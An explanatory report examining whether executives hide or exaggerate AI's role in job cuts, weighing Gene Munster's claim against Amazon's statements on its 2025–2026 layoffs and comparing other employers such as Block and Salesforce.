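# Executives' reluctance to discuss AI job cuts after Amodei's Davos warning

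## What Amodei said at Davos and what Munster claimed about executives

During 2025 and early 2026, large American companies cut tens of thousands of office jobs while spending heavily on artificial intelligence. Some named AI as a reason, and others cited bureaucracy, costs or a weak market. Some observers thought executives were hiding AI's effect on their payrolls, while others thought executives were using AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway.

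The investor Gene Munster thought executives were hiding AI's effect on jobs. In a post on X on 23 January 2026, he wrote that AI's effect on the workforce is "hard to talk about" and pointed to two recent events. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had warned about unemployment in an interview three days earlier. Amazon was cutting office jobs, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had attributed the cuts to company culture.

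### The Davos interview

Amodei gave the interview on 20 January at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Emma Tucker, editor-in-chief of the Wall Street Journal, interviewed him, according to Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026). She asked whether businesses, policymakers and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI's impact. He began his answer with "No," according to the transcript in Chiang's *Read With Me*.

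Amodei also said that AI would bring very high economic growth and "potentially also very high unemployment and inequality". In the past, fast growth had meant plenty of work for everyone. But he said that 5 or 10% GDP growth alongside 10% unemployment was "not logically inconsistent at all", even though it had never happened before.

This claim is weak and, deliberately or not, careful. Amodei said only that two things can occur together, and he gave no probability or date for the 10%. Unemployment of 10% would still be high, more than double the 4.3% US rate that Fortune (2026) reported in February.

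His example was software, where some engineering leads at Anthropic had told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what the company's model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced. He reasoned that engineers who do just 10% of the work still have a job, but "that's not going to last forever", and whole careers built over decades might disappear. He thought society could adjust, but he did not think there was "an awareness at all" of what was coming or of its magnitude. The remedies he named were better measurement of how people use AI, help for workers who must adapt or change jobs, and some role for government in spreading the gains.

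Several news reports presented the 10% as a possibility. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026) reproduces an account in which he says there "could be a future" with those numbers, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* also presented it as possible. Other reports mixed in an older, bolder forecast. In May 2025, Amodei had told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The regional site AI Coachella Valley combined that unemployment range with the growth figures from the Journal interview in *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026).

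The confusion is understandable, because Amodei had not withdrawn the older forecast. He repeated the warning in the same month as the Davos remark, in an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology", as Fortune (2026) recounted in July. The forecast, made in May 2025, covers May 2026 to May 2030, and if unemployment is at 5% when that period ends, what Amodei feared will not have happened. No unemployment figure could disprove the Davos remark. In July 2026, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. His argument bears only on the forecast, which still had almost four years to run.

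### Munster's post

Munster (2026) opened his short argument with the difficulty of the subject, then quoted Amodei on the lack of awareness and added that unemployment "could hit 10%". He recalled Jassy's statement from the previous autumn that Amazon's job cuts were "not even really AI driven", but countered that "the reality is AI is the primary driver of a leaner organization." From this he concluded that top executives find it difficult to speak openly about AI and jobs because doing so could harm "the mindset of remaining employees".

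Munster made three claims here, and any of them could be true or false without the others:

- **Cause:** AI is the main reason Amazon is becoming leaner.
- **Silence:** executives avoid saying so.
- **Motive:** they avoid it because of what it would do to the mindset of the people who stay.

An *AI-attributed cut* is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI caused it. An *AI-driven cut* is one that would not have happened, or not at that size, without AI, whatever the employer says. Munster alleged that Amazon's cuts were AI-driven and that Jassy declined to attribute them to AI, a combination called *under-attribution*.

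Munster offered no evidence for his claim about cause and just asserted it with the phrase "the reality is." He cited no internal document, no Amazon team whose work an AI system had taken over, and no figure for output per employee. Jassy's denial shows reluctance only if it was untrue. If Amazon cut jobs to remove layers of management, Jassy was just answering the question. Munster had already assumed that executives were keeping silent, and he used the denial as evidence of that silence. By that reasoning, an executive who credits AI confirms that AI is cutting jobs, and one who denies it confirms that the subject is hard to talk about, so only evidence from outside the executive's statement can show whether AI caused the cuts.

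Amodei's remark gives little support to Munster's claim that executives know what is causing the current layoffs and are keeping quiet about it. Amodei was talking about the future and said that people do not see it coming, so he was not describing executives who conceal what they know.

Munster knows the company he was writing about. He spent 21 years at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, where he covered Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook as an analyst, according to Deepwater Asset Management, the investment firm he co-founded and helps to run. He also has a financial interest in the answer. Deepwater manages or advises on more than $625 million and offers a product that tracks companies in AI, robotics and similar fields. It has also invested in Infinity Constellation, a holding company that sets up AI-based businesses in recruiting, tax and "virtual employees" for small firms. When it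 announced that investment, Deepwater wrote "legacy service providers beware".

Amazon's share price mattered little to Deepwater. The stock made up 0.21% of the firm's reported shareholdings at the end of 2025 and 0.92% three months later, according to 13Foresight's *2026 Q1 Portfolio Activity*, which compiles such filings. Deepwater had a larger interest in the general belief that AI already does the work of office staff, because that belief supports the value of AI start-ups and of the chipmakers Deepwater also held. Munster may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want evidence for a claim he presents as "the reality".

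Munster was not the first to suspect that companies understate AI's role in job cuts. Axios reporters wrote in May 2025 that "CEOs are afraid to talk about it". After speaking to scores of chief executives, they reported that companies were privately holding back on hiring until they knew whether AI could do the job, which few wanted to admit in public. Their claim is better grounded than Munster's post, though it rests on unnamed executives and concerns hiring more than layoffs. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts, told CFO Dive that he suspected companies were labeling some AI cuts "technological update". He said some companies "don't want press on it". Challenger attributed the silence to fear of bad publicity, while Munster attributed it to concern about morale, so evidence for one explanation does not necessarily support the other.

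### What Amazon had announced by 23 January

Munster wrote that Amazon had "outlined" its second phase of cuts "today", but the company had not yet announced it. On 23 January the public had only two press reports from the day before. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Amazon plans thousands more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026), two unnamed people said that a second round could begin the following Tuesday and would be about as large as the 14,000 cuts of October. An Amazon spokesperson declined to comment. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) added that managers had been free to cut in October or wait for the new year. Amazon itself had only signalled, in October, that more cuts might come in 2026.

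Amazon formally announced the job cuts on Wednesday 28 January, after accidentally sending staff an earlier memo, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Cuts Another 16,000 Jobs*. Amazon (2026) said it was cutting about 16,000 roles to reduce layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy, and did not give AI as a reason.

Munster's figure of 30,000 needs care as well. He referred to a "second phase of 30k job cuts", equated the cuts with 9% of corporate staff and dated their announcement to the previous October. A reader could take this to mean that the second phase alone came to 30,000. Someone at the Pakistani magazine Profit made that mistake with the Reuters story, which it ran as *Amazon plans 30,000 more corporate job cuts next week, sources say* (2026) above a text that gives 30,000 as the overall goal. The total covers both rounds:

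| Round | Jobs | Share of roughly 350,000 corporate staff |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 14,000 | 4.0% |
| January 2026 | about 16,000 | 4.6% |
| Both | about 30,000 | 8.6% |

So Munster's 9% is right for the two rounds together. If the January round alone had reached 30,000, Amazon would have cut 44,000 jobs, or more than 12% of its corporate staff. Amazon announced only 14,000 cuts in October, and the 30,000 target came from Reuters' sources. Asianet Newsable's report of Munster's post had the expected size of the January round about right, at 14,000 on top of the earlier 14,000.

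These slips don't affect the claim about cause, but the dates do matter to the argument. Jassy's denial was about the October round. As of 23 January, Amazon had given no explanation for the second round, so Munster was disputing Jassy's account of the October layoffs in order to interpret the later ones.

### Three routes from AI to a job cut

The quarrel over Amazon is partly about the word "driven". AI can lead to a job cut in at least three ways, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether to call the cut AI-driven.

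Harrow, an invented freight company, cuts 1,000 of its 10,000 office staff. It cuts 300 clerks because an AI system now reads and pays the invoices they used to handle. This is *substitution*, in which AI does the work of the people who leave. It cuts another 400 jobs, at $150,000 each, to free $60 million a year for AI computing power. No machine does their work, so Harrow drops some of their projects and spreads the rest among colleagues. This is *reallocation*. It cuts 200 route planners because managers expect AI to plan the routes by next year, although no such system works yet. These are *anticipatory cuts*. The last 100 cuts are unrelated to AI and happen because a large customer left.

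By the definition given above, 900 of Harrow's 1,000 job cuts are AI-driven, because they would not have happened without AI. If "AI-driven" meant only that AI had taken over the work of the people leaving, the number would be 300. A chief executive who says "this isn't really about AI" is using the narrower meaning and may not be lying.

The 200 anticipatory cuts would still be AI-driven even if the route-planning system fails and Harrow has to rehire, because managers acted on a belief about AI. But an outsider who sees no working system cannot easily tell a sincere belief from a pretext.

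Most analysts believe Amazon is cutting jobs to free money for AI investments such as data centers, according to Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?*. If this reallocation explains the cuts, Munster has a point about their cause, but Jassy could still credibly say that AI was not doing the work of the people he let go. Jassy's full statement to analysts was that the cuts were "not really financially driven and it's not even really AI-driven", and Munster quoted only the second half. If the analysts are right, the denial of a financial motive, which Munster left out, would be harder to defend than the part he quoted.

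### AI washing, the rival claim

On 7 January, two weeks before Munster's post, the research firm Oxford Economics argued nearly the reverse. It wrote that companies "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported, and suggested that some were using the technology as cover for routine cuts. Blaming AI for cuts made mainly for other reasons, such as weak demand or earlier overhiring, is commonly called *AI washing*. Harrow would be an example if the lost customer accounted for 900 of the 1,000 job cuts and the chief executive still attributed the cuts to AI.

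Blaming layoffs on AI lets a company sound modern instead of admitting that it hired too many people. Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", as quoted in a February article by Fortune (2026). In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that some companies blame AI for unrelated layoffs (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). Altman sells AI, as Amodei does, so a commercial interest in the technology does not lead everyone to Munster's view.

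The most concrete support comes from the research firm Forrester. Its analysts hear every week from clients whose chief executive has ordered them to replace a fifth of the staff with AI. When the analysts ask whether a tested AI application is ready to do those jobs, the answer is no nine times out of ten, according to Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*. Forrester concludes that most such layoffs are financially driven and that AI is a scapegoat. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Forrester probably hears mainly from unprepared companies, because those with working systems have less need to ask a consultant how to begin. The lack of a ready application also rules out only that AI has already replaced the workers. Companies could still be cutting jobs because they expect AI to do the work later, or to pay for AI spending.

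Employers attributed 55,000 US job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, or 4.5% of all announced cuts. Oxford Economics took the small share as a sign that AI was having little effect. But the figure depends on the reasons employers gave, so it is too low if Munster is right and too high if AI washing is common.

The two claims do part ways over other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | If under-attribution is common | If AI washing is common |
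|---|---|---|
| Private conversations and anonymous surveys | Executives credit AI with more cuts than they do in public | Executives credit AI with fewer cuts than they do in public |
| AI systems at the time of the cut | Companies that never mention AI already use it for the work of those who left | Companies that name AI have little in place |
| The following months | Output holds up with fewer staff | Output falls with demand, or the employer rehires |
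| Reactions to naming AI | Staff, customers or politicians punish it | Investors reward it |

Rehiring is the least reliable of these signs, because companies also rehire after they cut jobs in anticipation of AI and the cuts go wrong. The two claims can both be true, for different companies or even for one company speaking to different audiences.

If executives stay silent about AI job cuts to protect morale, as Munster claims, they should be more guarded with their own staff than with investors. Amazon did the opposite in October. Reuters reported that an internal letter had tied the cuts to AI and that Jassy later denied the link on a call with analysts. Staff can follow such calls too, so Jassy may have had them in mind, but Munster's example does not clearly fit his explanation.

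## How Amazon explained its job cuts

### The June email and the October note

In an email to staff on 17 June 2025, four months before Amazon's first large round of cuts, Andy Jassy wrote that the company would "need fewer people" in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work. He could not say exactly how this would balance out, but he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce within "the next few years", according to ITPro's *Andy Jassy memo warns staff that Amazon will "need fewer people"*.

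Fortune (2025) reported the email the same day, so investors could read it too. Within two weeks, Jassy repeated the message on the business channel CNBC. He said that, as with earlier technologies, "there will be fewer people doing some of the jobs" that AI starts to automate (Fortune, 2025).

The email counts against Munster's claim that executives avoid the subject to protect remaining employees' mindset, since Jassy was writing to Amazon's employees. But he gave no number and named no team, and such a vague forecast is easier to write than an explanation to people losing their jobs that week.

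Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, announced the 14,000 cuts in a note to staff on 28 October. Most of the note is about the company's structure. She described the cuts as a continuation of work begun in 2024 to remove layers and bureaucracy, and as a way of "shifting resources" toward the company's "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She said AI lets companies innovate much faster than before, so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly".

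Galetti did not write that AI had taken over anyone's work, and her argument doesn't match any of the three routes from AI to a job cut. Suppose Harrow, the invented freight company, removed a layer of managers because rivals with AI were launching new services faster. No machine would do the managers' work, then or later. Harrow would be cutting them to move faster, and any savings would be a side effect. The cuts would still be AI-driven if Harrow would otherwise have kept the managers. It is hard to say whether Amazon would have kept its managers without AI, because it was already removing them before Galetti gave AI as a reason.

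Journalists often took the note to mean more than this. *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) presented the layoffs as a sign that AI would replace middle managers first. *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI and efficiency*, a January 2026 Reuters story published by KSL, reported that Amazon had blamed the October cuts on AI and concerns about its culture.

Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel quickly pushed back, saying that "AI is not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions", according to *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*, a copy of a Verge article on techyes.pages.dev. She gave no specifics. Her statement doesn't rule out that AI could have caused a minority of the cuts, and even 5% of the 14,000 cuts would be 700 jobs.

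### The qualifier Munster left out

On Amazon's quarterly earnings call on 30 October, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment firm Evercore ISI, asked Jassy whether AI was making the company efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. Jassy replied that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

Munster quoted Jassy's denial without its last five words, although Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) had printed them the day after Jassy spoke. In the full quote, Jassy says that AI is not the cause of Amazon's job cuts yet and leaves open that it will be, which agrees with his June email. Without those words, he says that AI has little to do with the cuts. The denial was also twelve weeks old when Munster quoted it.

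Jassy's own explanation was "culture", by which he meant that a company that grows quickly for several years ends up with more people and more layers of management. He said the layers weaken the authority of those who do the work and slow decisions down. He added that being lean, flat and fast might never have mattered more than during the current "technology transformation".

The chief executive's explanation was close to what Galetti had written two days earlier. Both gave the company's structure as the main reason for the cuts and treated new technology as a reason to hurry. The two accounts therefore differ less than it first appears, even though the letter tied the cuts to AI and the chief executive denied the link. Amazon posted the letter on its public website the day Galetti sent it.

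Jassy was willing to talk to investors about AI that saves labor. Earlier in the same call, he said customers had used Transform, an Amazon AI agent for updating old software, to save 700,000 hours of manual work, or 335 years of a developer's time. Amazon sells such tools, so he also had a commercial reason to credit AI with the layoffs. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios that companies are under heavy pressure to show investors and boards that they are adopting AI. Jassy passed up a chance to do that, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. He may also have judged that the bad press would hurt Amazon more than the claim would help it.

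### The January note

Galetti wrote in her note of 28 January 2026 on the second round that many teams had finished reorganizing in October, while others had needed until January. The two rounds were therefore part of one program, and Munster had some reason to apply Jassy's explanation of the first to both.

In October, Galetti had written that "the world is changing quickly" and immediately discussed AI. In January, she wrote of "a world that's changing faster than ever" but, in the text that Amazon published, left AI out of the explanation. One possible reason is that the October paragraph had led to headlines that Amazon then had to rebut. Another is that a note about unfinished reorganizations did not need to repeat the whole case for them. The Reuters story still ran under a headline about AI.

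Galetti also addressed the fear that large cuts would now come every few months, saying, "That's not our plan." She added that every team would keep making adjustments.

### What the warehouse documents show

The best evidence that people at Amazon have considered avoiding the word "AI" concerns warehouse robots, not office jobs. A week before the October cuts, the New York Times reported on internal strategy documents about automation. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025) says Amazon's robotics team wanted to automate 75% of operations. The team expected that Amazon could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. By 2033 the number could pass 600,000, even if Amazon sold twice as many products, according to the Times excerpt in apicciano's *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*.

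According to People Matters, the documents also discussed replacing "automation" and "AI" with "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot", a word for a robot that works alongside people. They described plans to build Amazon's image as a "good corporate citizen" through community work.

Amazon replied that the documents gave an incomplete and misleading picture and seemed to reflect the view of a single team, not its overall hiring strategy. That may well be true, since large companies produce many proposals that nobody adopts. The 600,000 figure also counts people Amazon would never hire, not people it would lay off.

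The documents support a modest version of the claim that executives avoid the subject, because at least one team at Amazon saw the word "AI" as a problem to manage. They are weaker evidence for Munster's account of the motive, since the planners were worried about the company's public reputation, whereas Munster was writing about the morale of office workers.

### What Amazon said and did later in 2026

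Jassy repeated his explanation in his annual letter to shareholders in the spring of 2026. He wrote that the "primary reason" for flattening the organization over the past year was the wish to operate like "the world's biggest startup."

Jassy's clearest example of AI reducing the need for staff is in the same letter. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had to rebuild the software behind Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Jassy wrote that such a job might normally take 40 people about a year. Six engineers did it in 76 days with Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. That is roughly a thirtieth of the labor, or 456 person-days instead of about 14,600, counting calendar days.

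Jassy's example is a single case, which he presumably chose because it was impressive. The six engineers were also "very skilled", and the 40-person figure is an estimate of what might have happened. He told the story to show the value of starting over and did not mention layoffs. Still, an executive trying to hide AI's effect on staffing would be unlikely to include it in a letter to shareholders.

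Amazon kept its word about large rounds of layoffs at least through early December. Its publicly disclosed cuts for 2026 had reached roughly 17,250 by late October, according to Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026), and 16,000 of them came in the January round. The actual number may be higher, because Amazon does not publish a total.

Amazon continued to make smaller cuts across different kinds of work. In July, it confirmed layoffs in its artificial general intelligence unit (KIRO 7, *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group*, 2026). In October, it cut hundreds of retail jobs, including some in customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering (Bishop, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, 2026). On 1 December, it cut fewer than 1,000 more jobs in Kindle, books, human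 resources and Amazon Business (Betz, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, 2026).

Amazon again gave a structural explanation for the December cuts. Spokesperson Brad Glasser said the company had adjusted some teams so that it could "move fast as we innovate for customers", according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) attributes the cuts to bureaucracy left over from pandemic hiring. Despite the article's headline, Glasser does not say in the statement it quotes whether AI was a cause.

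### Four explanations for the cuts

Amazon has said that it hired too many people during the pandemic, when online shopping surged. Its total workforce doubled in those years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but most of those people work in warehouses and delivery, so the doubling is weak evidence of surplus office staff. Amazon had also cut 27,000 jobs between late 2022 and early 2023 to correct the same mistake. Outsiders cannot check how much surplus remained, because the company last gave a public figure for its corporate staff, about 350,000, in early 2023, as GeekWire noted. Estimates of the share of office staff cut in the two rounds also rely on that figure. Overhiring may explain some of the cuts, but it doesn't explain why the largest in Amazon's history came three years after the first correction.

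Amazon's claim that it had too many layers of management is its best-documented explanation. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Jassy had ordered leaders to raise the ratio of ordinary staff to managers by 15%. He gave that order before the June email and before anyone was asking Amazon about AI layoffs. His reasons were speed, ownership and less bureaucracy, much like those Galetti gave later. Amazon therefore did not invent the explanation in October to draw attention away from AI.

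But the order is too small to account for 30,000 job cuts. If the number of ordinary staff stays the same, raising the ratio of staff to managers by 15% means cutting about 13% of managers. For that to eliminate 30,000 jobs, Amazon would have needed some 230,000 managers, or two thirds of its corporate staff.

The cuts also reached well beyond management. GeekWire counted nearly 2,200 layoffs in Washington state, more than half of them in core product and engineering roles. *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026) links to that count and describes an August round in which Amazon laid off entry-level software engineers as well as a vice president. Some of the engineering roles may have been managers' jobs, and removing a manager can mean breaking up a team, but laying off an entry-level engineer does not remove a layer of management. Some of the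 January cuts happened because Amazon was closing its Fresh grocery stores and Go markets that week.

Chapman (2025) reported in *Amazon is pushing out thousands of workers into a job market* that Amazon was increasing its AI spending and cutting costs elsewhere when it announced the October cuts. Verdict linked the layoffs to this spending most directly. It argued that AI is the reason for them, but "not in the way many have assumed", because Amazon's profit does not cover what it wants to spend on data centers. The company therefore has to borrow, and to do so it has to keep its finances in good order.

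Amazon's accounts fit this well. Its capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, and by July 2026 it expected to spend $220 billion that year, most of it on AI, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Its free cash flow, roughly the cash left after paying for operations and equipment, was $14.8 billion over the twelve months to September 2025. A year later it was minus $42.4 billion, mainly because of AI investment, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

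The savings from job cuts are small beside these sums. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, an assumed round number, cutting them would save $6 billion a year, less than 3% of the planned spending for 2026 and about 7% of the increase over 2025. Severance offsets part of the savings at first. Amazon set aside $1.8 billion for it in the October round, or almost $130,000 per job.

Amazon can't have paid for its data centers by cutting office staff. But lower payroll would help its profit more than its cash. A company deducts salaries from profit immediately, while it spreads the cost of chips over five or six years and of a data center over thirty or more. Saving $6 billion on payroll would equal a noticeable 7.5% of Amazon's 2025 operating income of $80 billion. Management would have good reason to look for such savings if it wanted to reassure lenders and shareholders during a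 spending boom.

Jassy's denial of a financial motive seems weak in this light. Its defenders can point to Amazon's profits, which The Philadelphia Inquirer noted had jumped nearly 40% to about $21 billion in the quarter before the October cuts. But that figure overstates how well Amazon's own business did, because it includes a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on the company's investment in Anthropic. Galetti had also given "shifting resources" as one purpose of the cuts. Jassy may have meant only that Amazon was not short of money, which was true.

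There is little evidence that AI was already doing the work of the employees who left. Amazon has not named any system in its statements that took over the work of a team it cut. Some of the affected departments do handle routine requests that AI might take over. Before the October round, Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon planned to cut up to 15% of its human resources staff, and customer service was among the targets a year later.

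Jassy's story of the six engineers comes closest to such a case, but nobody in it loses a job. Plumb, a former employee, said that Amazon had also laid off prolific users of AI and was simply controlling costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Employees Speak Out* (2025). This is one person's view, and it does not rule out substitution. If AI lets five people do the work of six, the one laid off may also be a heavy user of AI.

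There is somewhat better evidence that Amazon cut jobs in anticipation of AI's effects. Jassy had forecast that AI would shrink Amazon's workforce. In her October note, Galetti referred to what he had said earlier in the year and wrote that she expected Amazon to find more places in 2026 to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains". The June email had used "efficiency gains" to describe the effects of AI. This is the closest Amazon came to linking the January round to the forecast, but the phrase is vague, and a company can also become more efficient by having fewer managers.

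Of the three routes, reallocation fits best. It is the only one supported by both a stated purpose, in Galetti's note, and a change in the accounts that would give Amazon a motive. Anticipation comes second and substitution a distant third. This evidence does not establish Munster's claim that AI was the "primary driver". Amazon had begun to remove management layers before the surge in AI spending, and it would probably have cut some office jobs anyway. AI may have made the cuts larger, but only internal budgets and planning documents could show by how much.

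### Concealment, timing or audience

If Amazon had told its staff one story and its investors another, the differences should follow the audience. They mostly follow the subject:

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Subject | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Jassy | Staff | Future workforce | Will make it smaller |
| By 1 July 2025 | Jassy | CNBC viewers | Future workforce | Fewer people in jobs it automates |
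| 28 October 2025 | Galetti | Staff and public | 14,000 cuts | A reason to be leaner |
| Late October 2025 | Nantel | Press | 14,000 cuts | Not the reason for most |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy | Analysts | 14,000 cuts | Not the cause "right now" |
| 28 January 2026 | Galetti | Staff and public | 16,000 cuts | No mention |
| December 2026 | Glasser | Press | Hundreds of cuts | No mention |

Jassy gave employees and television viewers the same forecast. When Amazon was dismissing people, its representatives played down AI or didn't mention it, whether they were addressing staff, analysts or reporters. The messages varied somewhat within October, but Amazon published them all or could expect others to.

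Jassy predicted that AI would shrink the corporate workforce within a few years, repeated this on television and later boasted to shareholders about a project that needed 6 people where 40 might have worked. These statements are hard to reconcile with outright concealment. A distinction between AI's present and future effects explains them better, because in October 2025 he said that AI had not yet begun to reduce staff in earnest.

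That reading is weak because the distinction covers only AI replacing workers. Amazon was already spending heavily on AI in October 2025, so if the cuts helped offset that spending, AI was contributing to them "right now". In that case, Jassy's answer would have been accurate about AI doing people's work but misleading about money, which is a limited form of under-attribution.

The other weak point is that Amazon can keep saying "not yet" indefinitely. Jassy's forecast allowed for a few years, so it was not overdue by December 2026. But by then Amazon had cut jobs in customer service and human resources, and its engineers were doing some work with a fraction of the usual staff. An employer that meant to tell people when AI began to replace them would have had to say by then whether AI had played any part in those cuts, and Glasser did not do so in the statement about team structure.

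## What other companies and AI leaders said in public

Munster generalized about top executives from a single company. Other executives spoke publicly about AI and jobs throughout 2026, though much more freely about the future of work than about why particular people were losing their jobs.

### Views at Davos

*CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout* (Shontell, 2026) described more than a dozen meetings with senior executives in the week of Amodei's interview. Their forecasts ranged from AI replacing all jobs to job growth over the next decade.

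Amodei thought software engineers were six to twelve months from being obsolete. An unnamed executive at a large technology company called AI a human "substitute" that would take over almost every job as it improved. The executive thought call center and customer support staff were already well on their way to irrelevance.

Several others disagreed. David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, thought the worry was overblown given current job numbers. Taso Du Val, who runs the freelancer network Toptal, saw demand for workers rising in many areas. An unnamed head of an AI start-up expected AI to create more jobs than it replaced. An unnamed head of an Asian technology company expected jobs to fall steeply over the next few years and then rise steeply.

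Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, was happy to talk about how AI agents had taken over some job functions at his 30,000-person company, including work in the IT department, without any job cuts. He had promised a few years earlier not to lay anyone off, so the IT staff became managers of the agents or retrained for other roles. The story is also good advertising for ServiceNow, which sells AI agents.

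Executives could evidently discuss the subject, at least when talking about the whole economy or about employees who had kept their jobs. Of the people Shontell named, only Amodei predicted heavy job losses, and the executive who called AI a substitute was anonymous. That fits Munster's view slightly, but two of the more hopeful executives were also anonymous.

### How employers described AI's role

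An employer announcing layoffs can say that AI is doing the work, that the money is going to AI, or that the company is preparing for a future that includes AI. It can also leave AI out of the explanation or deny that AI is the reason.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI had helped reduce his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase cut about 700 jobs in May 2026, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, outlined plans to rebuild around smaller, "AI-native" teams.

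| Role given to AI | Employer and date | Jobs cut | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets fewer people do the work | Salesforce, 2025 | Support staff down by about 4,000 | "I need less heads" |
| Lets fewer people do the work | Block, February 2026 | Over 4,000, more than 40% of staff | A "significantly smaller team" can "do more" |
| Shapes the future company | Coinbase, May 2026 | About 700 | "AI-native" teams |
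| Left out | Amazon, January 2026 | About 16,000 | Fewer layers, less bureaucracy |
| Left out | Block, November 2026 | Undisclosed | "better tools" |
| Denied | Block, March 2025 | 931 | Not "replacing folks with AI" |
| Denied | Microsoft, July 2026 | 4,800 | "not being replaced by AI" |
| Denied | Patreon, by August 2026 | 20% of staff | Not based on a belief that AI could replace humans |
| Denied | Etsy, August 2026 | 220 | "weren't driven by AI" |

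Other cases are harder to classify. A CNBC report quoted in Gruber (2026) listed Pinterest, CrowdStrike and Chegg among companies that had attributed layoffs to AI "reshaping their workforces". That phrase could cover substitution, reallocation or anticipatory cuts.

In October, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) listed Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger among companies with AI-related job cuts. The category includes jobs that employers considered redundant and jobs they cut to free money for AI. Microsoft's inclusion is therefore consistent with its claim that AI was not replacing the people it dismissed in July.

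Some investors think companies are cutting jobs mainly to move money into AI. In *AI isn't killing jobs yet*, Brady (2026) quoted Brad Conger, chief investment officer of Hirtle Callaghan, as saying that AI was not replacing jobs but that "job cuts are funding AI expenditures". Brady also cited a forecast from the research firm Gartner that the world would spend $2.5 trillion on AI in 2026. That sum shows that companies need money, but not that they got it from payroll. Amazon's savings from job cuts could cover only a small part of its planned capital spending.

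The table shows what employers were willing to say. Block's February announcement alone proves that the head of a large listed company could attribute thousands of layoffs to AI. The table cannot show whether any of the explanations were true, and it is a poor guide to how common each one is, because reporters chose these cases for what they said about AI. A company that cut jobs because of AI and kept quiet, which is the behavior Munster alleged, would not stand out in such a list.

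### Block's cut of nearly half its staff

Block owns the payment services Square and Cash App. On 26 February 2026, five weeks after Munster's post, it announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, told shareholders in a letter that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". He wrote that he would "rather get there honestly and on our own terms" than be forced into it later, and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. The letter is attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that US companies file with the securities regulator after major events.

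Dorsey gave his staff much the same explanation for the job cuts. In a message he also posted on X, he wrote that AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", were enabling a new way of working, as Fortune (2026) reported. He repeated the argument to analysts on the earnings call that day.

Block is the clearest counterexample to Munster's claim that executives avoid the subject. Stephen Innes of SPI Asset Management treated it as an exception to a real pattern, saying that some large employers had "downplayed the AI link" in recent cuts and that Block had not (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Innes did not name those employers.

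Block also complicates the claim about motive, because its leaders had the worry that Munster attributed to executives and still named AI. Dorsey preferred one large cut because a slow series of them can be "destructive to morale", Tech Brew (2026) reported. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief and operating chief, gave a similar reason in an interview for Estrada's *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (2026). Morale was their reason for cutting all at once, while Dorsey presented his candor about AI as a matter of honesty. Even so, their example shows that concern for remaining employees does not force an executive to stay silent.

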